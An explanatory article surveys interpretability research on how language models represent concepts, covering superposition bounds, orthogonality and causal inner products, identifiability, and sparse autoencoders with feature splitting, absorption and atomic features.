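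In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, despite this interference, by using directions that overlap slightly. They called this superposition. Garg and colleagues argue that language models appear to need it because so many concepts are relevant to generating text, although some researchers think the field has misdiagnosed superposition in real models.

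Superposition is plausible because high-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of nearly orthogonal directions, and because any one text involves few concepts. A sentence about tax law, for example, usually doesn't involve the Ming dynasty. Absent concepts add nothing to the activation, so they cause no interference.

### The number of concepts that fit

Garg and colleagues worked out how far this can go. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the formula from before, $f = z_1 a_1 + \dots + z_m a_m$. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum can recover each $z_i$ to within some error $\epsilon$:

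$$|\langle b_i, f \rangle - z_i| < \epsilon$$

This has to hold for every text in which at most $k$ of the $m$ concepts are active, with values between −1 and 1. Putting the sum for $f$ into the reading gives

$$\langle b_i, f \rangle = z_i \langle b_i, a_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$$

An accurate reading therefore needs $\langle b_i, a_i \rangle$ to be close to 1 and the total interference from the other active concepts to be small. The number of dimensions this takes depends on whether the reading has to be linear.

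| Method of reading | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any method | $k \log(m/k)$ are enough |
| Weighted sums only | $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ are necessary |

The result for arbitrary methods comes from compressed sensing, a field that Candès, Tao, Donoho and others developed in the mid-2000s to recover signals from few measurements. One compressed sensing method searches all the combinations of concepts that would produce the activation and picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which a weighted sum can't do.

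In both cases $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed $k$ and $\epsilon$, doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of concepts that fit. The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with $k$, the number of active concepts, than with $m$. Doubling $k$ roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the search method and roughly quadruples them for weighted sums.

The $k^2$ comes from how small the overlaps between concept vectors must be. Garg and colleagues' construction gives each concept a random vector, with each entry either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, and uses it as both probe and representation vector. If every overlap is smaller than $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active concepts cause a total error below $\epsilon$. Allowing twice as many active concepts therefore requires halving the overlaps, which takes four times as many dimensions with random vectors.

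Proving that no other arrangement does much better is harder. The dot products $\langle b_i, a_j \rangle$ form an $m \times m$ table. Its rank, the largest number of rows with none a combination of the others, is at most $d$ because each vector has only $d$ numbers. In 2003 Noga Alon showed that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $d$ is too small, the table has a large entry off the diagonal, and two concepts interfere.

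The proof needs many interfering pairs, so Garg and colleagues apply Alon's result to every group of about $m/4k$ concepts, each of which must contain at least one such pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are enough pairs for some probe to receive interference of more than $\epsilon/k$ from at least $2k$ concepts. At least $k$ of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so a text that contained $k$ of those concepts and no others would produce an error above $\epsilon$.

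Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for probes that only have to give a correct yes or no, by placing each text on the right side of a threshold, provided that $k$ is below $\sqrt{m}$. The bound still holds if the reading passes through a function such as ReLU, because ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. It covers every combination of up to $k$ concepts, unlike Cover's formula, which counts arbitrary labellings of a fixed set of points. Garg and colleagues leave open what a reader with two layers could do. They also note that a later layer applies only as many probes as it has neurons, so it can't extract every stored concept at once.

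The proof has to work with probes and representation vectors together because crowding among representation vectors alone does no harm. Garg and colleagues show this with a strange construction. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, all of length 1, and set

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$$

With $\lambda = 3$, any two representation vectors are only about 26 degrees apart, and so are any two probe vectors. Each concept's probe vector is about 84 degrees from its own representation vector. The readings are still accurate if $d$ is large enough, because the shared part $a^*$ adds almost nothing to any probe's reading. The small angles between representation vectors would wrongly suggest that the concepts are too mixed to read separately.

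The construction depends on long vectors, here about 3.2 in length. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length at most 1 and the error shrinks to zero, each concept's probe and representation vectors must coincide and different concepts must be orthogonal. Orthogonality is therefore the efficient arrangement when vectors have to be short, but concepts can be read accurately without being orthogonal.

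### Typical texts and the worst possible text

The bounds cover every combination of concepts, including ones that no one would ever write, so they can differ greatly from what happens in ordinary text. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. Suppose each concept has a random direction that also serves as its probe vector, and a probe looks for an absent concept in a text with 20 other active concepts, each at strength 1.

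| The 20 active concepts | Interference |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random, so that overlaps partly cancel | about 0.07 ($\sqrt{20}/64$) |
| All with an overlap of 1/64 in the same direction | 0.31 (20/64) |
| The 20 with the largest positive overlaps among a million | about 1.4 |

A present concept should give a reading of 1, and the threshold for counting it as present is 0.5. Typical interference is about a seventh of that threshold, and even 20 typical overlaps in the same direction would not reach it. But the 20 concepts out of a million that overlap most with an absent concept would together push its reading above 1. Garg and colleagues' guarantee is cautious for this reason. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, their calculation guarantees random directions with overlaps below about 0.12, which keeps the error under 0.5 only when no more than four concepts are active.

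Real texts lie between these extremes, because the concepts in them are related. A report on a trial is likely to be about law, crime and evidence. If related concepts also have similar directions, their overlaps add up instead of cancelling. Twenty overlaps of 0.05 with the same sign produce an interference of 1.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this in features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Groups of features that tend to be active in the same texts lay much closer together than they would in a random arrangement. The estimate of 0.07 is therefore probably too optimistic for probes that reuse the representation vectors unchanged. A trained probe can tilt away from the concepts that most often occur with its own, as the tense probe in the example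 tilts away from sentiment, but doing so requires a longer vector.

### A theorem that requires right angles

Ordinary training may fail to find an exact probe even when one exists. Suppose that in an image model, redness adds (1, 0) to the embedding and roundness adds (0.6, 0.8). A classifier for redness is trained on three images: one with neither property, one only red, and one both red and round. The boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between the first two images, so the classifier labels an image red if its first number exceeds 0.5. An image that is only round has 0.6 there, so it is wrongly labeled red. If the third training image had been only round, the same method would have found the exact probe direction, (1, −0.75), and correctly classified an image that is both red and round.

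Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what properties an embedding must have if this kind of failure never occurs. They consider a fixed image model and linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts. They set three requirements.

- **Divisibility:** every combination of concept values has a region of the space that the classifiers assign to it.
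- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all the others.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

For $m$ yes-or-no concepts, Uselis and colleagues prove their theorem for two kinds of permitted training set. One kind contains any $2^{m-1} + 1$ combinations, which is one more than half. The other needs only $m + 1$, a starting combination and its $m$ neighbours, each of which differs from it in a single concept. If the requirements hold and the classifiers come from gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss, the embedding of a combination $c = (c_1, \dots, c_m)$ must have the form

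$$f_c = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{m,c_m}$$

where $u_{i,0}$ and $u_{i,1}$ are the contributions of concept $i$ when it is absent and present. The steps $u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}$ must also be orthogonal for different concepts.

The proof uses the fact that, on separable data, this kind of training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two groups, where each group includes all the points between its members. In the small training set around an image that is neither red nor round, only one neighbour is red, so that neighbour lies exactly at the edge of the margin. Every combination of colour and shape is the only red or the only non-red example in some permitted training set, and stability means that the classifier is the same for all these sets. All red images must therefore receive one score for redness and all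 other images another, whatever their shape.

Comparing neighbouring training sets then shows that the shortest line joins two images that differ only in redness. The step from not red to red runs along the redness classifier's direction and has the same length for every shape, which is why the embedding is a sum. Changing the shape leaves the redness score unchanged, so the step for roundness must be at right angles to the redness classifier, and hence to the step for redness. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that sums with steps at right angles are enough for the classifiers to work on all combinations.

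The result depends on stability, which is a demanding assumption. Uselis and colleagues describe exact stability as an idealisation, and they give examples in which linear classifiers get every combination right even though the embeddings are not sums.

### The evidence from image models, and text

Uselis and colleagues tested three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, on datasets with known combinations of properties such as shape, size, colour and position. They estimated each value's contribution to the embedding by averaging the embeddings of all images that share that value, such as all squares. They then kept only the directions that their probes used, rescaled them so that the embeddings varied equally along each, and measured how much of the variation the sums of these contributions explained.

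The sums accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Steps for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 (0 is orthogonal), compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for steps for the same concept. In an untrained network, the average for different concepts was 0.32, so training seems to make concepts more orthogonal. Models whose embeddings were closer to sums also did better on combinations that the probes had not seen in training, but this is a correlation, and the models differ in many other ways. Roughly half of the variation doesn't fit the theorem's form, so the models only roughly match the predicted geometry.

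To apply the theorem to text, we would have to describe each text by a list of concepts that can occur in every combination, and ignore which concept belongs to which word. The theorem also assumes one fixed embedding per input and classifiers that are retrained on different data. A text embedding model with probes on top fits this fairly well. A language model fits less well, because its later layers learn together with the earlier ones, on one body of text, to predict tokens that depend on several concepts jointly.

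The theorem also rules out superposition, since $m$ orthogonal steps need at least $m$ dimensions. This doesn't contradict Garg and colleagues, because they allow only a few concepts to be active at a time, while Uselis and colleagues require the classifiers to handle every combination. The theorem could therefore apply to a modest set of concepts that combine freely, such as tense, sentiment and formality, but not to all the concepts a language model represents.

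### Whether angles belong to the model

All these angles depend on the ordinary dot product, and training gives no reason to prefer it at a language model's last layer. The model's predictions depend only on the dot product of that layer's activation with each token's vector. If someone doubled the first number in every token vector and halved the first number in every activation, the predictions would stay the same. But two orthogonal differences between token vectors, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are only 53 degrees apart.

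Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made this argument and proposed redefining the dot product to reflect meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. They call a redefined dot product a causal inner product if it makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

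To find one, Park and colleagues assume that knowing one such concept for a random word in the vocabulary says little about the other. Knowing that a word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to a family of possible dot products, from which they chose the simplest without a principle for preferring it:

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \, \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1} \, v$$

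Here $\mathrm{Cov}(g)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. Using this product has the same effect as whitening the token vectors (stretching and shrinking the space until they vary equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary dot products. *ConceptBasis* (2026) points out that a rotation could not have this effect, because it preserves all angles.

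Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA 2. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between word pairs, such as "queen" minus "king". For 26 of the concepts, the differences between pairs left out of the average aligned with this direction much more than the differences between random pairs did. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. When they multiplied the gender direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}$ and added the result to the activation after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same.

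Golechha and colleagues object that the orthogonality would appear whatever the model had learned. They mainly criticize a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.), which extended the approach to more than 900 concepts arranged in hierarchies. Golechha and colleagues applied the same method to emotions and found joy and sadness nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also found orthogonality with made-up categories of unrelated objects and with random token vectors from an untrained model.

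The reason is partly mathematical. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists properties that whitened vectors always have: their average is zero, they vary equally in every direction, and their average squared length is $d$. If their lengths are similar, the typical cosine between two of them is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as it is for random directions. In LLaMA 2 this is 1/64, and it would be about the same for a vocabulary of nonsense words.

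The objection also weakens the steering result. At the last layer, the gender vector's effect on the odds of "King" against "king" is proportional to the causal inner product of the gender direction with the difference between those two tokens. The lack of a side effect is therefore the same near-orthogonality measured another way, and most arbitrary directions would show it too. The switch from "king" to "queen" and the agreement between word pairs are still evidence about gender, because whitening alone doesn't explain them.

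Some departures from orthogonality may also be informative. Capitalisation overlapped with the differences between most pairs of languages, but not with the difference between French and Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules. Other overlaps, such as those among pairs of languages, could arise simply because the same words appear in several concepts.

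Whitening can still be useful. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a dictionary learned from token vectors had meaningful features only when the vectors were whitened first. Researchers also still use the causal inner product, for example to compare concept directions across languages in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026). But Park and colleagues did not test this inner product on the activations of intermediate layers, where most work on disentanglement takes place.

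Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the dispute comes down to which dot product supports the claim of orthogonality. Their analysis also shows why interference is a safer quantity to measure. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates of the activations, a representation vector $a$ becomes $Aa$, while a probe vector $b$ becomes $A^{-\top}b$. Angles between representation vectors generally change, but

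$$\langle A^{-\top} b, A a \rangle = \langle b, a \rangle$$

so every reading and all interference stay the same. In the example with tense and sentiment, a change of coordinates can turn (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1) while leaving (1, 0) alone. The two concepts are then orthogonal, yet no probe reads them any better than before. The same is possible for any set of concepts whose representation vectors are linearly independent.

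### The distance each purpose needs

To classify texts by a single concept, a probe needs a gap between its readings for texts with and without the concept that is large compared with the spread of those readings, which includes interference from other concepts. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the probe needs low interference from the concepts that occur with it, and the angles between representation vectors matter only through their effect on the probe's length.

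Steering with a representation vector also requires low interference, because adding the vector shifts every other concept's reading by the amount the vector interferes with that concept. The representation vectors themselves may still overlap.

Orthogonality is most convenient when removing a concept. The usual method deletes everything along the concept's direction. Deleting everything along the tense direction (1, 0) from (1.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), which removes part of the sentiment vector as well as the tense. An alternative is to measure the strength of the tense with a separate probe, which gives 1, and subtract that multiple of the tense's representation vector. This leaves (0.6, 0.8), exactly the sentiment vector. If the two representation vectors were orthogonal, the usual method would also leave the sentiment vector intact.

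Uselis and colleagues' theorem shows that orthogonality also helps when a probe has to learn from only some combinations of concepts. But according to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), training concept directions for orthogonality alone would most likely produce random orthogonal directions that no longer track their concepts.

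## Sparse: splitting an activation into a few active parts

A linear probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. Nobody has a list of everything a language model represents, so researchers also want to find concepts from the activations alone. This requires a further assumption, because very different sets of concepts can produce exactly the same activations. Most researchers assume sparsity, meaning that few concepts are active in any one text. Their main tool for applying this assumption is the sparse autoencoder.

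### Why the data cannot show the true axes

Imagine that an activation has only two numbers, $z_1$ for how formal a text is and $z_2$ for how positive it is. They vary independently, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of the points is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every side. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities,

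$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

which are also independent and Gaussian. Someone who sees only the points can't tell whether the texts vary in formality and positivity or in two mixtures of them. Collecting more texts doesn't help, since both descriptions predict the same cloud.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem is general. Two or more independent factors with continuous distributions can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new factors that have the same joint distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one. The data fit both sets equally well, but a method that separates the old factors mixes the new ones. For most distributions, a rotation would change the joint distribution, but a recombination can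 also bend the space. For example, two uniform factors fill a square, and a rotation would tilt it. Converting each factor to a Gaussian one, rotating, and converting back mixes the factors and still fills the original square evenly.

This bending doesn't arise if concepts combine only through weighted sums, as in the linear formula for activations. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that the true axes can then be recovered if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. But concepts in text are not independent, and the classical method needs at least as many dimensions as factors, while superposition means there are more concepts than dimensions.

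*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, stresses that the theorem covers arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that favours the right answer, if the method's assumptions match that structure. The assumptions methods made at the time did not match well enough. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models with six methods, the random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

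### How sparsity breaks the tie

Now suppose that the two concepts are rare, so that most texts with either of them have only one. Most of the points then lie along the two axes, in the shape of a cross. The point (1, 0) has one non-zero coordinate. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes it to (0.71, 0.71), which has two, and raises the sum of their sizes from 1 to 1.41. Only the true axes describe most of the points with a single non-zero number. Sparsity doesn't determine the order or sign of these axes, but each concept still has its own axis.

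The same reasoning works when there are more concepts than dimensions. Three rare concepts in a plane produce three visible lines of points, even though no set of perpendicular axes could match all three. Besides assuming sparsity, researchers can choose between decompositions that otherwise fit equally well by labeling some of the concepts, or by assuming that a concept tends to stay active over successive tokens.

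### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* proposed using sparse autoencoders to find the overlapping directions that superposition would produce. The resulting features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than directions from other methods.

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation $f$, turns it into a long list of mostly zero strengths $\hat z$, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

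$$\hat z = \sigma\big(W(f - c)\big), \qquad \hat f = D\hat z + c$$

The encoder subtracts a learned vector $c$, which lies near the centre of the activations. Each row of $W$ is a probe vector, so multiplying by $W$ gives one weighted sum per dictionary entry. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these sums to zero. It may be ReLU, which removes only the negative sums, or a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining sum by the matching direction, a column of $D$, and adds the results. The columns of $D$ are therefore estimates of representation vectors.

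Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $c$ on millions of activations to make the reconstruction error small. With a top-k rule, that error is the main thing to minimise. With ReLU, a penalty on the strengths has to produce the sparsity. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, writes this objective as the average of

$$\lVert f - \hat f \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j \hat z_j$$

where every column of $D$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the fixed length, training could halve all the strengths and double all the columns, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

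*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses typical proportions, with a dictionary of 4,096 entries for Pythia-160M's 768-number activations and a top-k rule that keeps 40 entries for each token.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a concept's strength. If a concept has a true strength of 1 and its own entry, the objective is $(1 - \hat z)^2 + 2\lambda \hat z$, which is smallest at $\hat z = 1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the autoencoder estimates the strength as 0.9. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out in *From superposition to sparse codes* that statisticians have known about this shrinkage since 1996. A top-k rule avoids it but allows as many active entries for a one-word reply as for a dense legal argument.

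### Three concepts in two dimensions

To see what such an encoder can and cannot recover, suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two have a dot product of −0.5. The autoencoder uses these directions in both its encoder and decoder, with a ReLU between the two and $c = 0$.

| Active concepts | Activation | Weighted sums | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
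| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is active, its reading is exact. Its interference makes the other two readings negative, and ReLU sets them to zero. Dorrell describes a 2026 result by Cui and co-workers, who proved that sparse autoencoders recover features under extreme sparsity if no two directions have a positive dot product.

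When two concepts are active, each halves the other's reading, so the autoencoder rebuilds only half of the activation. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

The error with two concepts, however, comes from the encoder. Using at most two of the directions with positive strengths, only concepts 1 and 2 at full strength produce (0.5, 0.87), and a search through the combinations would find this. No weighted sum followed by ReLU can recover these strengths. As in the earlier example of a third concept in a plane, the weights for concept 1 would have to be orthogonal to two different directions. Klindt and colleagues attribute a general shortfall to this cause, arguing that a single weighted sum per entry is too simple to achieve the recovery that compressed sensing shows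 is possible.

Requiring positive strengths also matters here. If the autoencoder allowed negative strengths, it could incorrectly describe the same activation as concept 3 at a strength of −1, using one entry instead of two.

### What theory guarantees

A set of concepts is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible answer, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Klindt and colleagues argue for identifiability in two steps. First, they cite a proof that networks trained to classify inputs can learn the hidden factors behind the data up to a linear transformation. Compressed sensing then recovers the factors if few are active and there are enough dimensions, which is the $k \log(m/k)$ condition from Garg and colleagues' table. This argument has two gaps. The proof assumes as many dimensions as factors, but there are fewer dimensions than factors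 in superposition. Compressed sensing also assumes that the directions are already known, whereas an autoencoder has to learn them.

Nelson and colleagues ask for something easier to check, that two training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and the same strengths. They prove that this follows from a set of conditions:

- Both autoencoders rebuild almost every activation with a small error.
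- Entries that the data use together point in clearly different directions, so that no combination of them nearly cancels out.
- No two entries always occur together, and for every entry there are pairs of texts that share it and no other.
- Within each combination of entries, the strengths vary freely.

The difference between the two runs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The paper also proves that finding the same dictionary each time isn't enough to guarantee the same strengths. In the example with three concepts, adding 0.5 to every strength leaves the activation unchanged, so (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) rebuild it equally well from the same dictionary.

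The table compares their autoencoders on synthetic data with 4,096 known concepts and on activations from Pythia-160M. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched entries from two runs. Overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Similarity, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic | Similarity, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
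| Standard top-k | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also a penalty on entries that nearly cancel out | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data, the full set of changes works almost perfectly. The standard autoencoder was at a disadvantage there because half of the true strengths were negative, and it needs two entries to represent a concept whose strength can be positive or negative. On Pythia, an overlap of 0.40 means that two standard runs agree on about 23 of the 40 entries for a typical token. The five-step encoder rebuilt Pythia's activations most accurately, but its runs agreed with each other least. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that real activations don't meet the conditions, including the requirement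 that the error be small. The error was 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data.

These results concern the directions and leave open what the strengths mean. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a meaning from next-token prediction. In their model of text, hidden concepts with a limited number of values generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that the activation from which a language model predicts that token is then approximately

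$$f \approx \sum_i a_i \log p_i + b$$

where $p_i$ is the probability, given the text so far, that a concept has a particular value, such as that the tense is past. The proof has three conditions. The token vectors must differ in enough directions to span the space, the distribution of concepts must change little from one next token to another, and the text must leave almost no doubt about its concepts. The last condition is doubtful in the middle of a sentence, where a model often has to guess what is coming.

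If the formula holds, an ordinary sparse autoencoder penalises the wrong numbers, the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a concept that is certainly present contributes nothing, while one with a probability of 1% contributes −4.6 times its vector. Pushing these logarithms towards zero would favour descriptions in which many concepts are present. Liu and colleagues therefore drop ReLU from the encoder and apply the penalty to a smooth approximation of the probabilities.

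Liu and colleagues compared the resulting features with estimates from labelled word pairs for the 27 concepts used by Park and colleagues. Across five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the correlations were mostly between 0.70 and 0.80 for their best version, and between 0.60 and 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The comparison may favour their method, because the estimates come from linear classifiers and the method's features are close to linear, while an autoencoder's features are zero for most texts. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the improvement was not statistically significant. Even with the formula, Liu and colleagues rely on the same sparsity assumption, because they note that many different mixtures would produce the same activations.

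### Splitting and absorption

Two training runs can agree and both be wrong if the objective favours a wrong answer. This happens when one concept includes another. Suppose that text about a dog adds (1, 0) to an activation, and that text about a labrador also adds (0, 1). Both dictionaries in the table rebuild every activation exactly.

| Dictionary entries | Strengths for another dog | Strengths for a labrador | Sum for a labrador |
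|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has fewer active entries and therefore a lower penalty, so training pushes toward it. But its "dog" entry no longer activates for labradors. This is called feature absorption, where a narrow feature takes over part of a broad one. One example from real dictionaries is a feature for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the reconstruction stays perfect whatever fraction of the broad feature the narrow one absorbs, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal absorption. In disentanglement terms, the dog entry no longer contains the whole dog concept, and the labrador entry is no longer isolated from that concept.

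In feature splitting, several specific entries replace a general one. For example, a dictionary might have separate entries for labradors, poodles and every other breed, but none for dogs in general. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for digits, letters and ASCII characters within base64 when they used a larger dictionary.

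Dorrell proves that, when the objective penalizes strengths, a dictionary can't be optimal if one of its features is active only when another is, whatever the angle between them. Among 3,700 features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Dorrell found no pair that broke this rule on the kind of text used in training. Pairs did break it on code and on French and German Wikipedia, where one feature for French loan words was active throughout the French articles. The lack of nested features on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about whether the model itself represents dogs in general, because the method would have removed such features anyway.

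The same objective keeps splitting features as the dictionary gets more entries. If two entries are active for one activation, a single new entry that points straight at the activation can rebuild it with a smaller total strength, just as a direct route is shorter than a detour. Dorrell shows that, in the limit, every direction in which the data lie gets its own entry, so the dictionary has memorised the data and no longer separates activations into parts.

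Sparse autoencoders can split a concept even when it contains no narrower concepts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders that split a yes-or-no property, the position of a name in a sentence, into ten or more features. Each feature was active for a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. The groups were more similar across training runs than chance would explain, so randomness in training wasn't the only cause. In a toy model with two round clusters of points, a randomly initialised autoencoder with many entries had a lower loss than the ideal autoencoder with two.

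### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting eventually stops, and that large dictionaries recover both broad and narrow concepts. If splitting never stopped, a larger dictionary would only classify texts more finely.

One analysis based on the linear formula assumes that $M$ "atomic" features produce every activation exactly, with at most $K$ of them active in any text. It also assumes that the features' strengths are positive and that combinations of up to $2K$ of their directions never nearly cancel out. If every combination of $K$ atoms also occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, the atoms are unique in a strong sense. No other exact dictionary can use fewer active entries per text, and a smaller one must use at least twice as many for some texts.

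In their illustration, a person always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for both. This saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and has to add a second word meaning "no sidewalk". The vocabulary is then as large as one with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one.

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than $M$, and they rebuild activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. A dictionary of $m$ entries approximately recovers atom $i$ if

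$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. An atom therefore has to be common compared with all the atoms beyond the first $m$ put together. As $m$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more and more of the most common atoms.

The proof assumes that the autoencoder uses the correct $K$ and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that each atom appears reasonably often without any given other atom, which fails for dogs and labradors because the labrador atom never appears without the dog atom. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees that the features are active on the right texts, but it doesn't fully determine the directions of the child features, which can include some of the parent's direction.

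The guarantee also covers only a small share of the atoms. If the $i$-th atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows like $\sqrt m$, so making the dictionary 32 times larger raises that number less than sixfold. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share than the guarantee covers.

The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data will share features that are common in both datasets, and that large enough dictionaries will contain both parent and child features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, with 32 active entries per text in the smallest and 128 in the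 largest.

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match at all five larger dictionary sizes (72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the other). Two directions matched if their cosine was at least 0.7, which means an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Such a match would almost never occur by chance in thousands of dimensions, but two matching features can still differ considerably. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the match rate was usually about 1% and never above 15%.

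They tested the third prediction on place names, biological species and the first letters of words, all of which have known hierarchies. At every level, recovery was best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 entries. The table uses words that start with "a" to show what happens to a parent feature as dictionaries grow. It gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the best feature for "a" in the Gemini dictionaries.

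| Dictionary entries | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate features for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had each absorbed part of the parent feature, which reappeared in the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues call the intermediate features molecules, because they combine several atoms in one direction. Another molecule, in a 4,096-entry dictionary, responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate features in the largest dictionary. But Peng and colleagues use the largest dictionary's entries as stand-ins for atoms, so this comparison can't show that each of those entries is a single atom.

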